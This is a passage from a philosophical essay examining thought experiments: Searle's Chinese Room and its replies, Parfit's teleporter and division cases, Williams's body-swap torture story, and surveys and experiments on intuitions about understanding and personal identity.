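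That last step is doubtful. Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains solve the equations we need to catch a cricket ball, although most of us could not solve them. So something inside a person can do what the person cannot. It can also be a mistake to conclude that a whole lacks something because its parts lack it. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Daniel Dennett asked which part of a man enjoys a pizza. The man enjoys it although no part of him does, and Dennett thinks people make this kind of mistake when they deny that a system understands because none of its parts do.

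Searle considers the suggestion that he would contain two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replies that the English one knows the stories are about restaurants, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" follows "squiggle squiggle". That describes what Searle is aware of while he follows the rules, but the dispute is over whether the Chinese subsystem knows more.

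Searle has a better objection to the systems reply, which is that it may attribute understanding to too many things. We could describe his stomach as processing information, and if running some program with an input and an output were enough for understanding, his stomach might understand too. Supporters of the systems reply need to explain which systems understand and why, though it helps their case that the room, unlike a stomach, can answer questions about a restaurant.

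Imagining the scene from the inside does not settle this dispute. A reader who imagines having memorised the rules learns, at most, what Searle would notice. If someone else inside Searle understands Chinese, Searle's point of view won't include them, just as imagining being attached to Thomson's violinist leaves out the violinist's point of view.

### Writing out the conversation

Supporters of the virtual-mind reply agree that Searle doesn't understand Chinese, but they think a running program might create a new mind that does, distinct from both Searle and the whole system. Similarly, a games console can run a clever character who speaks Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English, and neither character is the console.

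The philosopher David Cole supports this reply by filling in a part of the story that Searle left out. Schank's programs could answer only a few questions, all of them about other people. A program that talks like a native speaker would have to handle any question, so Cole gives examples of what someone outside might ask, such as "How tall are you?", "Where do you live?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers would not be Searle's, since his own height, address and breakfast have no influence on them. Cole adds that a program could also produce answers in Korean that express different memories and opinions and deny any knowledge of Chinese.

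Some critics think a computer could attach meanings to its symbols if it had cameras and arms. Searle imagines his room inside such a robot and replies that the camera's signals would just be more squiggles to him. But nobody would blame Searle if the robot destroyed much of Tokyo, and the two could also answer the same question differently. Asked in Chinese what it sees, the robot might answer "I see you!", while Searle, asked in English over the phone, would say he sees only the walls of the room.

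Cole concludes that if running the program creates any understanding of Chinese, that understanding belongs to someone other than Searle. So Searle's failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that the program creates no understanding. This seems right, and we can see it by reading the questions and thinking about whose answers they would get, without imagining being anyone.

However, the written conversation doesn't show that anyone is there. A novelist can also write a character's answers to all these questions, but the answers would not be true of the novelist, and it doesn't follow that anybody ate the breakfast. Roger Penrose, who sides with Searle, finds it very implausible that someone could bring about an understanding of Chinese by following rules without this affecting their own consciousness.

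### The worker's point of view

Searle's story doesn't quite fit his method. He proposed testing a theory of mind by asking what it would be like if his own mind worked on its principles. John Haugeland objects that Searle instead asks what it would be like if he consciously carried out the steps that, according to the theory, are enough to produce another mind. If Searle's own mind worked as the theory describes, he would presumably not notice the rules, any more than he notices his neurons firing when he reads English. He would just understand Chinese, and nothing about it would seem odd to him.

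Margaret Boden similarly points out that the person in the story is conscious, unlike the central processor whose part they play. The reader takes up this person's perspective and so misses the larger picture. She thinks that people understand English and see bean sprouts, and that their brains make this possible without doing either themselves.

Cole reverses the story by imagining that each of his neurons is conscious and knows when it is firing or squirting chemicals at its neighbours. These neurons would find it implausible that together they produced someone who understands English. They might even think in Chinese. But Cole does understand English, so the point of view of the parts is a poor guide to what the whole can do.

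In another variation, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons one at a time. When the first one fails, surgeons install an artificial replacement that Searle operates by radio from his room. Whenever a light goes on, Searle looks up what to do and turns some switches, and the replacement behaves just as the old neuron did. Searle has no idea what Otto is thinking, but nobody would conclude that Otto no longer understands what people say to him. As the disease progresses, Searle takes over more neurons, and Otto's behaviour never changes. Searle can say that Otto's understanding gradually disappears, but he needs a reason other than his own ignorance of Otto's thoughts, which was just as complete when he controlled only one neuron.

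Gottfried Leibniz used a similar thought experiment with no worker in it. He imagined a machine that seems to think and feel, enlarged until we could walk around inside it as we would in a mill. We would see parts pushing each other but nothing that could explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that a machine cannot perceive.

Leibniz's reader visits the mechanism, whereas Searle's reader is part of it. A visitor can miss thinking that is going on. If we walked around inside an enlarged human brain, we would see neurons and squirts of chemicals but no thoughts, even though people with brains do think. Searle can claim an advantage here, since he knows what understanding a language is like and can tell that he doesn't understand Chinese.

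Searle gives up that advantage in one of his own replies. Some critics suggested a program that simulates every nerve firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines a man running it with water pipes, opening and closing valves that correspond to the connections between neurons. He says that the man doesn't understand Chinese, and "neither do the water pipes". But he can't know this about the pipes from the inside. Like Leibniz, he looks at a mechanism and finds it hard to believe it could have a mind.

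### From seeming to being

Hauser disputes Searle's conclusion that he understands no Chinese in the room. Searle infers this from the fact that it seems to him that he doesn't understand it. The inference is usually safe, because when people don't know a language, both they and everyone around them can tell. But Searle designed his story so that these two kinds of evidence conflict, since everyone outside thinks he understands Chinese and only he disagrees. Hauser suggests that he might understand it unconsciously.

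Hauser argues that trusting Searle's own impression in this situation already assumes that thinking is a matter of conscious experience. Functionalists deny this, holding that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in producing behaviour and other mental states. The story would therefore persuade only people who already reject the theory it is meant to test. Searle would not object to being described as relying on his own impression, since the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* quotes his advice to "always insist on the first-person point of view".

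But the evidence from outside is more mixed than Hauser allows. The man stays at his desk after the warning about the fire, and he can't tell anyone in English what he has been writing about. A functionalist can count these failures against him, because a person who understood a fire warning would normally run. So there is a good case that the man doesn't understand Chinese, and it doesn't rest on how things seem to him. This helps Searle's argument less than it might appear, because many of his critics already accept that the man doesn't understand and claim only that something else does.

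### Slow minds and dark rooms

Dennett called the Chinese Room an "intuition pump", a term he coined while discussing it with the writer Douglas Hofstadter. The term refers to a story that gets a particular reaction out of its readers. Dennett meant it as a criticism here, since he thinks the details that produce the reaction are misleading. In his letter about the pizza, he says the mistake about parts and wholes is hidden in the "bits of paper". Searle had used that phrase to mock the idea that a man and some bits of paper might together understand Chinese, and it suggests a few sheets on a desk.

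Suppose a program needs a hundred billion multiplications for each word it produces, a realistic order of magnitude for a large language model. A man who did one every ten seconds without sleeping would need about 32,000 years per word. Hauser thinks running the program by hand probably exceeds human powers. Searle would be far too slow to hold a conversation if he worked on paper, and he would almost certainly make mistakes that ruined the output if he worked in his head.

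The story is coherent even if no real person could do what Searle does in it. Hauser grants, in a note, that a case can break the laws of nature and still count against the claim that computation must produce thought in every possible circumstance. We can give Searle an endless life and perfect concentration without contradiction. But then it is less clear whether he would understand Chinese. Hauser suspects that if he could perform such a feat of memory and calculation, he would come to know what the symbols mean. Readers who find Searle's verdict obvious have probably imagined an ordinary man with a thick book, much as Dennett thinks readers of the Mary story imagine someone who merely knows a lot.

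In a 1990 reply to Searle in Scientific American, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland describe a luminous room. Someone who doubts that light consists of electromagnetic waves stands in a dark room and waves a magnet about. According to Maxwell's theory, moving a magnet should produce such waves, but the room stays dark, so the doubter concludes that the theory is false. The magnet does produce waves, but they are invisible because a hand moves it only a few times a second, while visible light oscillates hundreds of trillions of times a second. Steven Pinker thinks that Searle has likewise slowed thought down until we no longer recognise it as understanding.

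The luminous room shows that an obvious verdict about a slow process can be wrong, but it does not show that Searle's is wrong. We reject the doubter's conclusion about light because we have overwhelming independent evidence for Maxwell's theory, and we have no comparable evidence that understanding is a kind of computation.

Searle's critics also disagree among themselves about whether speed matters. Pinker thinks slowness changes only what we are willing to call understanding. Dennett thinks it makes a real difference, because a creature too slow to deal with its changing surroundings is not intelligent in practice, however complicated it is. Tim Maudlin disagrees with Dennett, arguing that extreme slowness violates no necessary condition on thinking or consciousness. Being quick-witted is also different from understanding. Meeting aliens who processed information a thousand times faster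 than we do would not show that we fail to understand our own languages.

Maudlin seems to be right about understanding. If so, Searle's critics can't dismiss the room for being slow, but its slowness still gives us a reason to distrust our first reaction to it.

The Churchlands also thought the room was too unlike a brain, which has many parts working at once. Searle responded with a gymnasium full of people who know no Chinese and each follow a few of the rules, and found it equally obvious that neither the individuals nor the group would understand anything. The Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich had published a similar story in 1961. In it, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours, and learn the next day that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. No student sees the whole calculation, so a reader who denies that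 the stadium understood Portuguese can't be relying on what it was like to be the stadium.

### The program is no longer science fiction

Some critics refused to judge the story because its central assumption was too remote. In 2001 Robert Damper wrote that a program able to pass for a Chinese speaker was so far beyond existing technology that it was "science fiction", and asked what we could learn from such a fanciful idea. The Churchlands accepted in 1990 that no one knew what function would produce the conversation of a conscious person, but they thought a suitable computer could calculate it, whatever it was.

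This objection no longer holds. Since late 2022 the public has been able to use language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text, that converse fluently in Chinese and many other languages. The story is still unrealistic in having a man run the program by hand.

Language models do not refute Searle, because he assumed from the start that the room's answers would be perfect. The forum post *AI prediction case study 3* points out that his argument sets no limit on what a computer can do. He meant his conclusion to cover every program, including those that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, and a sufficiently patient person could carry out a language model's calculations on paper.

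In 1980, readers had to imagine the conversation, and few imagined much of it. Now they can have one with a chatbot, and can ask it how tall it is or whether it has had breakfast. People who use chatbots every day may find Searle's verdict less obvious than he did. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues that chatbots understand some of what they say in the way people understand quantum mechanics, well enough to make predictions but without a deeper grasp of why the equations are as they are.

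Asking the program itself whether it understands is not much help. In 2024 ChatGPT answered that it understood English words and, minutes later, that it lacked genuine comprehension. A model's answers about itself depend heavily on how its makers trained it, so neither answer is strong evidence. The Stanford entry raises the possibility that a program could use language as well as people do in every context and still not "really" understand. Nobody could then ever detect the missing understanding, and it would make no difference to anything we use language for. Searle would answer that understanding makes a difference to whoever has it.

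### Putting people in the room

Christian Kaernbach (2005) tried something like Searle's story on real people. Participants learned the rules of a finite field, a small number system in which adding and multiplying never lead outside the system. For example, if every result is replaced by its remainder after division by five, 3 plus 4 is 2. Kaernbach replaced the numbers with letters, so participants saw only rules for combining letters. They first used a table and later knew the rules by heart, like Searle when he leaves the room.

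The participants mastered the rules but did not report knowing what the letters stood for. To test whether they had some unconscious grasp of the arithmetic, Kaernbach compared the pattern of their reaction times with that of a group who had been told about the numbers. The two patterns were very similar, but he could explain the similarity by memory load and by the way one response prepares people for the next, and he found no trace of hidden understanding.

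This modestly supports the verdict about Searle, and it comes from people who followed rules rather than imagining doing so. It provides very little evidence about the virtual-mind reply, which Kaernbach hoped to test, because defenders of that reply think a program capable of open-ended conversation might create a mind, and no one expects a small table of letters to do so.

In a late 2020 survey, 1,030 professional philosophers gave an opinion on the Chinese Room. Of these, 67.1 per cent accepted or leaned towards "doesn't understand" and 17.8 per cent "understands", while most of the rest gave some other answer. Searle's verdict is popular among philosophers, though less popular than Jackson's verdict on Mary is among the general public.

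The result is hard to interpret because the question in PhilPeople's *Survey questions*, "Chinese room: doesn't understand or understands?", does not specify whether it is about the man, the room or a mind that the program might create. A philosopher who accepts the systems reply thinks that the man doesn't understand but the system does, and so could honestly have chosen either answer.

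## Does the teleporter have to be imagined from the inside?

Derek Parfit's teleporter seems to call for imagining from the inside more directly than the Chinese Room does. Readers have to judge whether they themselves would survive the trip, and the natural way to do that is to imagine waking up at the other end.

Parfit tells the story in the first person in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, an extract from his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. He presses a green button in a cubicle on Earth. A scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell. The information travels by radio to Mars in three minutes, and a machine there builds an exactly similar brain and body out of new matter. He had been nervous, but his wife grinned when he told her at breakfast, since she has often made such trips and there is nothing wrong with her. He seems to lose and regain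 consciousness at once, and finds himself in a different cubicle with the cut from that morning's shave still on his lip.

Some readers think the teleporter is simply the fastest way to travel. Others think the traveller dies when he presses the button, and that the person on Mars, whom Parfit calls his Replica, is somebody new who seems to remember the traveller's life.

Several years and many trips later, he presses the button and stays conscious. The attendant explains that a new scanner records people without destroying them, and that in an hour he can talk to himself on Mars over the intercom. Then a man in a white coat takes him aside and tells him that the new scanner damages the heart. He will be quite healthy on Mars, but on Earth he should expect heart failure within days.

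Parfit calls this the Branch-Line Case, because the man on Earth is on a short branch line while the replica has forty years ahead on the main line. When the man on Earth pinches himself, the replica feels nothing, so it seems clear that they are two people. The replica tries to console the man by telling him that he loves the man's wife, will care for the children with her, and will finish the man's book. The dying man finds this only a little consoling.

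The branch line is a problem for anyone who judged the ordinary trip by imagining it from the inside, because waking up on Mars would feel the same to the replica whether or not the original was still alive on Earth. Parfit's use of "I" on both planets also makes it easy to assume that the traveller has arrived. The philosopher Robin Attfield raised this in the discussion after Parfit's *A Response* (1987). He complained that the opening passage, read straightforwardly, just assumes that the traveller and the replica are identical, and he doubted that this was coherent.

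### Why Parfit thinks a replica is good enough

People who decide that the replica is someone else tend to conclude that the man on the branch line faces something almost as bad as ordinary death. Parfit disagrees, and uses the example of an operation to argue that destruction followed by replication is about as good as ordinary survival.

In the case he calls My Division, he is one of three identical triplets. His body is fatally injured, and so are the brains of his two brothers. Surgeons divide his brain and transplant one half into each brother's body. Both of the people who wake up seem to remember his life and have his character. The argument runs roughly as follows:

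1. I would survive if surgeons transplanted my whole brain into a brother's body.
2. People have survived with only half of their brain working.
3. So I would survive if surgeons transplanted half of my brain and destroyed the other half.
4. If they transplant both halves, my relation to each of the resulting people is the same as my relation to the single survivor would have been.
5. But I am not identical to either of the two resulting people.
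6. So my relation to them contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, although neither of them is me.

The premise that I am neither of them needs some defence. I cannot easily be both, because they could live at opposite ends of the Earth, forget each other's faces and one day play tennis as strangers. It is hard to believe that one person would then be playing against himself. I also cannot be just one of them, because the two halves are exactly alike and nothing would make me one rather than the other. So "neither" is the best description. But it would be odd to call this death. Parfit asks how "a double success" could be a failure. He compares someone who dreads division to someone who thinks that taking a drug that doubles his years of life would be dying.

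Parfit thinks what matters is psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that link a person to someone in the future. The man on the branch line has this relation to his replica too. But after division the memories depend on a surviving part of the brain, while after teleportation they depend on a radio signal. So a reader could accept everything Parfit says about division and still think the traveller to Mars loses something important.

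In 1987 Parfit added a courtroom scene in which the man on Earth once committed a crime and a court convicts his replica, Backup, who protests that he did not even exist at the time. Most of us would side with Backup because he isn't the criminal, and we would hardly think about the unusual cause of his apparent memories. Parfit infers that we believe in a deep further fact of identity, beyond all the physical and psychological connections. This is a fair point about what people believe, but it does less to show that the cause is unimportant, because someone who stopped believing in the further fact might decide that the brain had mattered all along.

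Parfit himself holds that there is no further fact, a view he calls reductionism. On this view, whether I will be one of the two people after the division is an empty question. Similarly, when the French Socialist Party split in 1881, someone could have asked whether it had ceased to exist or continued as one of the two new parties. A person who knew all the details of the split could know just what had happened without answering that question.

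Parfit also uses the teleporter to argue that identity can depend on something trivial. Suppose we say that the replica on Mars is me as long as there is only one. Scientists on Io, a moon of Jupiter, then use the same recording to build a second. At that moment I cease to exist, and a new person begins to exist in the body on Mars, though nobody there notices any change. Bernard Williams thought that my survival could not depend on events near Jupiter. Parfit replies that no plausible account of identity can avoid this sort of result, and that what matters on Mars is the same whether or not the second replica exists.

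A reader can follow all this without imagining waking up as anyone. Parfit also explains why imagining it would not help. Suppose I survived the division as one of the two people. I would believe that I had survived, but I would know that the other person believed the same just as firmly, so I could not trust my own belief. If I could not learn who had survived by going through the operation, I can't learn it by imagining the operation either.

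Parfit does ask readers to imagine divided consciousness from the inside. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the fibres that connect the two halves of the brain. In Parfit's simplified version of the tests that followed, a patient looks at a screen that is red on the left and blue on the right. When asked which colour he sees, he writes "Red" with one hand and "Blue" with the other. Parfit imagines being able to divide his own mind like this for ten minutes during a physics exam, so that he can try two methods at once. In each stream of consciousness he sees his other hand writing but is unaware of the thoughts behind it, and afterwards he suddenly seems to remember both calculations. He thinks we can imagine what this would be like. That helps to make divided consciousness intelligible, though the patients had already shown that it is possible.

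### One operation told in two ways

The first premise about the brain transplant relies on readers agreeing that they would go where their brain and memories go. *The Self and the Future* (Williams, 1970) had already shown that describing a case differently can easily weaken readers' confidence in this kind of judgment.

Williams imagines a machine that swaps the information in the brains of two people, A and B. Afterwards, the person in A's body has B's character and seems to remember B's life, and vice versa. Before the swap, the experimenter announces that he will give one of the two resulting people $100,000 and torture the other. He asks A and B to choose, on purely selfish grounds, who should get what.

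Suppose A asks for the money to go to B's body and B asks for it to go to A's. The experimenter gives the money to the person in A's body and tortures the person in B's. The person being tortured will remember A's choice and complain that this is what he tried to avoid, while the other will congratulate himself on having chosen wisely. It looks as though A and B have swapped bodies. It also fits that, if A hoped to leave his anxieties behind with his old brain, the person in B's body will report that he still has them.

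Williams then describes one side of the exchange between A and B again, in a way that makes it seem quite different. Someone who has you in his power says that he will torture you tomorrow, and you are frightened. He adds that by then you will have forgotten his warning and everything else you now remember. You will also have new impressions of your past, copied from another living person's brain, that exactly fit that person's life. None of this is reassuring. You can imagine waking up after an accident in great pain and with no memory, or going mad and thinking that you are George IV, and either would be a terrible thing to happen to you.

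The captor keeps saying "you" and hardly mentions the other person. Williams tests whether leaving the other person out makes the difference by building up to the full exchange in stages. At each stage, A knows that torture will follow.

1. A loses all his memories.
2. A loses his memories, and his character changes.
3. A's character changes, and he acquires false memories that fit nobody's life.
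4. A's new character and false memories fit those of an actual person, B.
5. The experimenter copies them from B's brain, leaving B unchanged.
6. The experimenter does the same, but also gives B the character and memories of A.

A plainly has reason to fear the torture if he will merely have lost his memory, and no later change seems to give him a reason to stop. It can hardly help A that his false memories match someone's life, or that they came from that person's brain. The final change affects only B. Anyone who thinks A escapes the torture in the full exchange must say that the person left in A's body is not A. But that person is exactly like the one left in A's body when B is unchanged, and in that case nobody else could be A. On this view, A must have ceased to exist at some earlier stage, and it is hard to say which.

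In Williams's two versions, the third-person telling favours the view that we go where our minds go, and the first-person telling favours the body, which he points out is the opposite of what people might expect. He ends by tentatively suggesting that A should choose for the pain to go to B's body. The exchange looks convincing partly because it is so neat. If the experimenter had stopped before changing B, or gone on to make two people with A's memories, we would have had much more trouble describing the result.

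Williams's case for fear rests on a principle as well as a felt reaction. He suggests that no psychological state I am in tomorrow will stop me from undergoing pain, except one such as unconsciousness that excludes pain altogether. Readers can assess this principle calmly, and it seems true. However, it covers only pain that happens to me, so it does not settle the question at issue, which is whether the person in my body tomorrow will still be me.

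### Following the word "you"

Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the Self and the Future*, argues that the torture story does not support the bodily view. He adds another story in which your captor says that he will torture you tomorrow. Overnight you will undergo a procedure that leaves your memories and character intact, but you will wake up in a strange body with a different brain. The person who now has that body will wake up in yours and receive a reward. This story is as frightening and as easy to follow as Williams's.

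The physical and psychological connections are the same in both stories, but in Williams's version you stay in your body with someone else's memories, while in Ninan's you leave your body and keep your memories. If both are possible, the facts about bodies, brains and minds do not determine who you will be. Philosophers call this the simple view. Its rival, the complex view, holds that identity depends on some kind of physical or psychological continuity, and the bodily and psychological theories are both versions of it. Ninan concludes that the first-person stories together support the simple view, but not that it is true, because he grants that the story about A and B still supports the complex view.

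One objection is that Ninan has just stipulated that the person in the strange body is you. He replies that Williams's captor made a stipulation too, and that philosophers routinely reason this way. When someone asks us to imagine that Richard Nixon lost an election, we simply suppose that the loser is Nixon, without first describing a losing candidate in neutral terms and working out whether he is Nixon. We can make sense of the description, which is some evidence that the situation is possible, though further argument could outweigh it.

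But because such descriptions are so easy to follow, they are weaker evidence. Many people could also follow a captor's announcement that you will wake up tomorrow as a baby in Peru, with no memories and no connection to your present brain. If we fear for whoever the speaker calls "you", our fear is little evidence of who we would actually become.

Velleman (1996), in *Self to Self*, builds on an observation from an earlier essay by Williams to explain why we can imagine so much from the inside. If Velleman imagines being Napoleon, he might imagine the battlefield at Austerlitz as Napoleon saw it, the noise as Napoleon heard it and the feel of the tunic against Napoleon's hand. Velleman does not appear in the image and is not imagining anything about himself, so being able to imagine this gives him no reason to think that he could have been Napoleon.

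Velleman thinks philosophers forget this when they discuss surgery. To find out whether a patient would survive an operation on his brain, they ask whether he could look forward to waking up. But looking forward to it may amount to picturing the recovery room through the eyes of whoever wakes up there. The patient could do that even if someone else were going to wake up there. In a footnote, Velleman says he believes Williams made this mistake himself in "The Self and the Future".

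The same applies to the teleporter. A reader can picture the cubicle on Mars and feel the cut on the upper lip. Imagining these things shows that the replica would have experiences, which nobody in the debate disputes.

Velleman does not dismiss anticipation altogether. He suggests that we most want a future point of view that we can reach in the first person, and that we mistake this for wanting to be the same person as someone in the future. Memory gives us this kind of access to past experiences. Forming an intention gives us similar access to the future, because we represent the action from the point of view of the person who will carry it out. Velleman agrees with Parfit that identity is not what matters, but he is stricter about what does. Parfit gives some weight to the mere persistence of a character trait, while Velleman counts only connections that give access to another point of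 view. A replica with your temper but none of your memories or intentions would therefore preserve a little of what matters on Parfit's view, but apparently nothing on Velleman's.

### Is fear evidence of survival?

Williams holds that a theory of identity has to respect a fear unless it can show what is wrong with that fear. He does not think every fear is reasonable. Someone terrified of heights who learns they will soon be on top of a mountain has much less to fear if they will have lost the phobia by then. Pain is different, because how unpleasant it is hardly depends on a person's character or beliefs.

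Williams also doubts that A could use the answer that it is undecidable whether the victim will be him. If I know that one of five people will get hurt, I can fear that it will be me and hope that it won't, because it will eventually turn out one way or the other. If nothing will ever settle the matter, I don't know what to feel. I treat the victim as me if I imagine the pain as mine, and as someone else if I refuse to imagine it. I also couldn't expect to feel something halfway between pain and no pain.

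Parfit agrees that a pain cannot be partly mine, and says that Williams argues this well. He considers a range of cases in which scientists replace some proportion of his cells with exact duplicates. The resulting person is clearly him if they replace one per cent, and replacing all of them amounts to teletransportation. In the middle of the range, according to the reductionist, once we know which cells they replaced, there is nothing more to find out. Most people cannot accept this about themselves, and insist that if someone will be in pain tomorrow, either they will feel it or they won't.

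For Parfit, this reaction is evidence of what we believe, and he argues that the belief is false. A theory of identity therefore has to explain our fear, among other things, and accepting the theory may change that fear. If he knew that a replica of him would be in pain after his death, he says, he would not anticipate that pain with fear, and his relation to himself tomorrow is no closer than his relation to a replica. He admits that this is hard to keep in mind. Going over the arguments stuns his concern for his own future for a while, but his old belief returns when he forgets them.

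Parfit seems to be right that fear cannot establish who survives, because readers feel it equally in Williams's torture story and in Ninan's. But he also depends on readers' verdicts, since his argument about division starts from the claim that I would survive a transplant of my whole brain. Someone might suspect that this verdict comes from the beliefs he wants us to give up, but Parfit offers a reason for it. A patient who receives a new heart is still the same patient, and receiving a whole new body is the limiting case of receiving new organs. Readers can decide whether that comparison is fair without imagining themselves waking up from the operation.

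### A world with teleporters in it

Some philosophers doubt that we can learn anything from such strange stories. W. V. Quine suggested that philosophers who use science fiction expect our words to have more meaning than "our past needs" have given them. Parfit replies that this would be a good objection if we had no reactions to the stories. But most of us react strongly, and he thinks our reactions express beliefs about ourselves, not about words.

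In her 1988 book *Real People*, which argues for studying personal identity without thought experiments, Kathleen Wilkes made the more specific objection that philosophers leave the background world undescribed. If people divided like amoebas, we would want to know how often it happened, whether they could predict or prevent it, and how it had changed marriage, property and punishment.

Parfit's world has similar gaps. He does not say whether people keep spare recordings of themselves in case of accidents, or who owns the house when two people claim it. Readers of Gettier's story can fill in what it leaves out from what they know about job applications, but nobody has any experience of life with teleporters. Even the wife's reassuring grin is unreliable evidence, because if the teleporter kills people, the woman at breakfast is a replica who would grin in the same way.

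These gaps prevent us from working out what people in Parfit's world would say about replicas, because people who had grown up with teleporters might use "same person" differently than we do. But his argument depends only on the replica being exactly like the traveller in body and mind. This follows from the description of the machine, provided that a person's mental life depends on the state of their brain.

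In 1987 the philosopher Grant Gillett raised objections much like Wilkes's, and Parfit accepted some of them. He agreed that if we imagine away the natural facts on which our concepts depend, it may be pointless to ask what we would say. But he used bizarre cases to learn about our beliefs, and most of us are not merely baffled by them. He also distinguished technical from deep impossibility. Nobody will ever be able to copy a brain exactly, but only for technical reasons, whereas he thought Gillett's example of floating iron was deeply impossible. He gave little weight to his own case of fusion, in which two people become one, because he agreed that it raises many doubts.

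This is a good defence of the claim that the stories reveal what we believe. But to show that replication is about as good as survival, Parfit needs the verdicts about transplants and division to be true, not just widely shared.

Read (2015), in *The Tale Parfit Tells*, criticises Parfit's story as literature. He thinks Parfit stops too early, just as the man on Mars begins to speak, and that the distance between the planets hides the rivalry between the two men. He contrasts it with Christopher Nolan's film *The Prestige*, based on Christopher Priest's novel, in which a magician called Angier acquires a machine that leaves him where he is and creates a duplicate a short distance away. The first time it works, one Angier shoots the other. In every later performance, the Angier who stays behind falls through a trapdoor and drowns in a tank. Read argues that two people who can talk to each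 other, or reach for the same pistol, are obviously different people, and that Parfit's calm about the branch line risks "a kind of emotional illiteracy".

Read is unfair to Parfit in some respects. Like Read, Parfit thinks the replica is a different person, and he does continue the story past the intercom, with the replica's feeble attempt at consolation. He also considers rivalry after a division, when both people would want to write the same book and the woman he loves could not give each of them her undivided attention. He thinks this could make division somewhat worse than ordinary survival, but nowhere near as bad as death.

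Read does have a point that the setting seems innocuous and may well soften our reaction. The film makes it much harder to forget the man in the tank. But this does not show that readers must imagine drowning to judge the case, because they can take his death into account as soon as someone mentions it. Angier says it took courage to climb into the machine every night without knowing whether he would be the man taking the bow or the man in the tank. This raises Parfit's question again, because Parfit would say there was nothing for Angier to know.

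### What do most people say?

Much of this debate assumes that Williams's two stories produce opposite verdicts. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* reviews the earlier evidence and adds two experiments. In 2005 Blok, Newman and Rips found that people thought a patient survived a brain transplant if his memories came through intact, and did not survive if they were lost. Nichols and Bruno repeated this in 2010, but the difference was modest: average ratings were 5.95 and 4.09 on a scale from 0 to 9. They also found that most people expected to feel pain after doctors had wiped their memories, as Williams predicted. Switching between the first and the third person made no significant difference, so being put in the victim's place does not seem to explain the conflict.

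For the first new experiment, the researchers recruited 1,517 people online but excluded more than half, mostly for failing comprehension questions about the story. The remaining 733 each read one of eight versions, all in the second person. In some, doctors moved the reader's brain into a new body, and in others they wiped the reader's brain to stop an infection. The procedure either succeeded or failed, and painful injections either followed or did not. Readers then answered yes or no to "Do you survive the procedure?" or, if there were injections, to a question about whether they would feel the pain.

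A majority said yes in every version, even when the story left neither psychological nor bodily continuity, though fewer people thought they survived a failed transplant than a successful one. In a second experiment, with 1,109 people after similar exclusions, the researchers tried to change this by saying that the stream of consciousness had ended, giving the person who woke up a new name, or replacing the doctors with scientists who had no interest in whether the patient lived. Most people still said that they survived.

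The researchers conclude that people's verdicts are compatible and that most people have a very undemanding idea of survival, perhaps of a soul that needs no particular memories or body. That is possible, but the wording could also explain the verdicts. In ordinary English, a patient who wakes up after an operation has survived it, and someone could say so without any view about whether the patient is the same person. The question about pain also invites the answer yes, because it already calls the person given the injections "you". These experiments cannot settle how far a story's wording can shift verdicts in general.

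In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, Weaver and Turri tested a different assumption, which philosophers usually take for granted, that one person cannot be in two places at once. They ran six experiments with 656 participants in total. In the first, 100 people read about Derek, who uses a teleporter at home on Earth. In one version he wants to visit his wife on Venus, and a figure steps out there. In the other he also wants to visit his mother on Mars, and figures step out on both planets at the same moment. His house on Earth is then empty.

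Of the people who read about two figures, 70 per cent said Derek hugged both his wife and his mother, and 56 per cent ticked both Venus and Mars when asked where he was. Only one reader of the other version ticked both. When doctors instead transplanted the two halves of Derek's brain into two new bodies, 73 per cent said he hugged both women. The results were also similar when the figures fetched clothes instead of hugging relatives, when they stayed apart for a week, and when one gained five pounds while the other lost five.

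This somewhat weakens Parfit's claim that "neither" is the best description of division, because he thinks that calling two separate people the same person distorts our concept of a person. Most participants did not seem to find it distorting. They might think of Derek as one person with two bodies, much as he is one person with two hands. But Weaver and Turri's stories end before the two figures could lead separate lives for years, and the original never stays behind on Earth, so the stories leave out the man with the failing heart, whose death makes the branch line so disturbing.

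In *Putting your money where your self is*, Woike, Collard and Hood (2020) asked 1,525 people to imagine that an accident in hyperspace would split them into two successors, and to choose between the two. For each of five things (memories, personality, body, friends and possessions), one successor would get the person's own and the other a stranger's. Across the 32 possible ways of dividing them, the researchers could measure how much each one mattered.

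In the first study, 704 participants divided $100,000 of compensation between the successors before the accident. Memory and personality had clear effects on the division, but body, friends and possessions did not. The most common choice was an equal split, though, and some participants may just have wanted to be fair. So in the second study, 821 participants had to leave an inheritance to only one successor. The odds of choosing a successor were about 9.5 times as high if that successor had the memories, 3.7 times as high for the personality, 1.6 times for the body and 1.5 times for the friends. Possessions made no significant difference. In both studies, some participants identified with both successors.

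These participants were thinking about their own future, and memory still counted for far more than the body. This fits badly with the idea that the first-person point of view favours the body. But deciding who gets an inheritance is much less frightening than waiting for torture, and people can do it by comparing two lists of features, without imagining being either successor.

Philosophers also disagree about the teleporter. In the late 2020 survey that included the Chinese Room, about 40 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that a traveller rebuilt from new matter dies, and about 35 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives. The two groups can imagine the arrival in the same way, since both expect a man to step out on Mars with the same cut on his lip, convinced that he has made the trip.

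## How much does the wording decide the verdict?

Bernard Williams described the same operation twice, and the two descriptions seem to support opposite verdicts. If judging a thought experiment is judging a text, it is unsurprising that different texts produce different reactions. But it is unclear whether Williams wrote two thought experiments or two versions of one.

### When are two tellings the same thought experiment?

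Isaac Newton imagined a bucket of water hanging from a tightly twisted rope. When we let go, the rope unwinds and the bucket spins. At first the water stays flat, although the bucket is moving relative to it. The water gradually picks up the motion until it spins with the bucket and its surface curves up at the sides. The water is now at rest relative to the bucket, so its motion relative to the bucket cannot explain the curve. On one reading, Newton concluded that the water was spinning relative to space itself. In 1883 the physicist Ernst Mach argued that the curve shows only that the water is spinning relative to the earth or the fixed stars.

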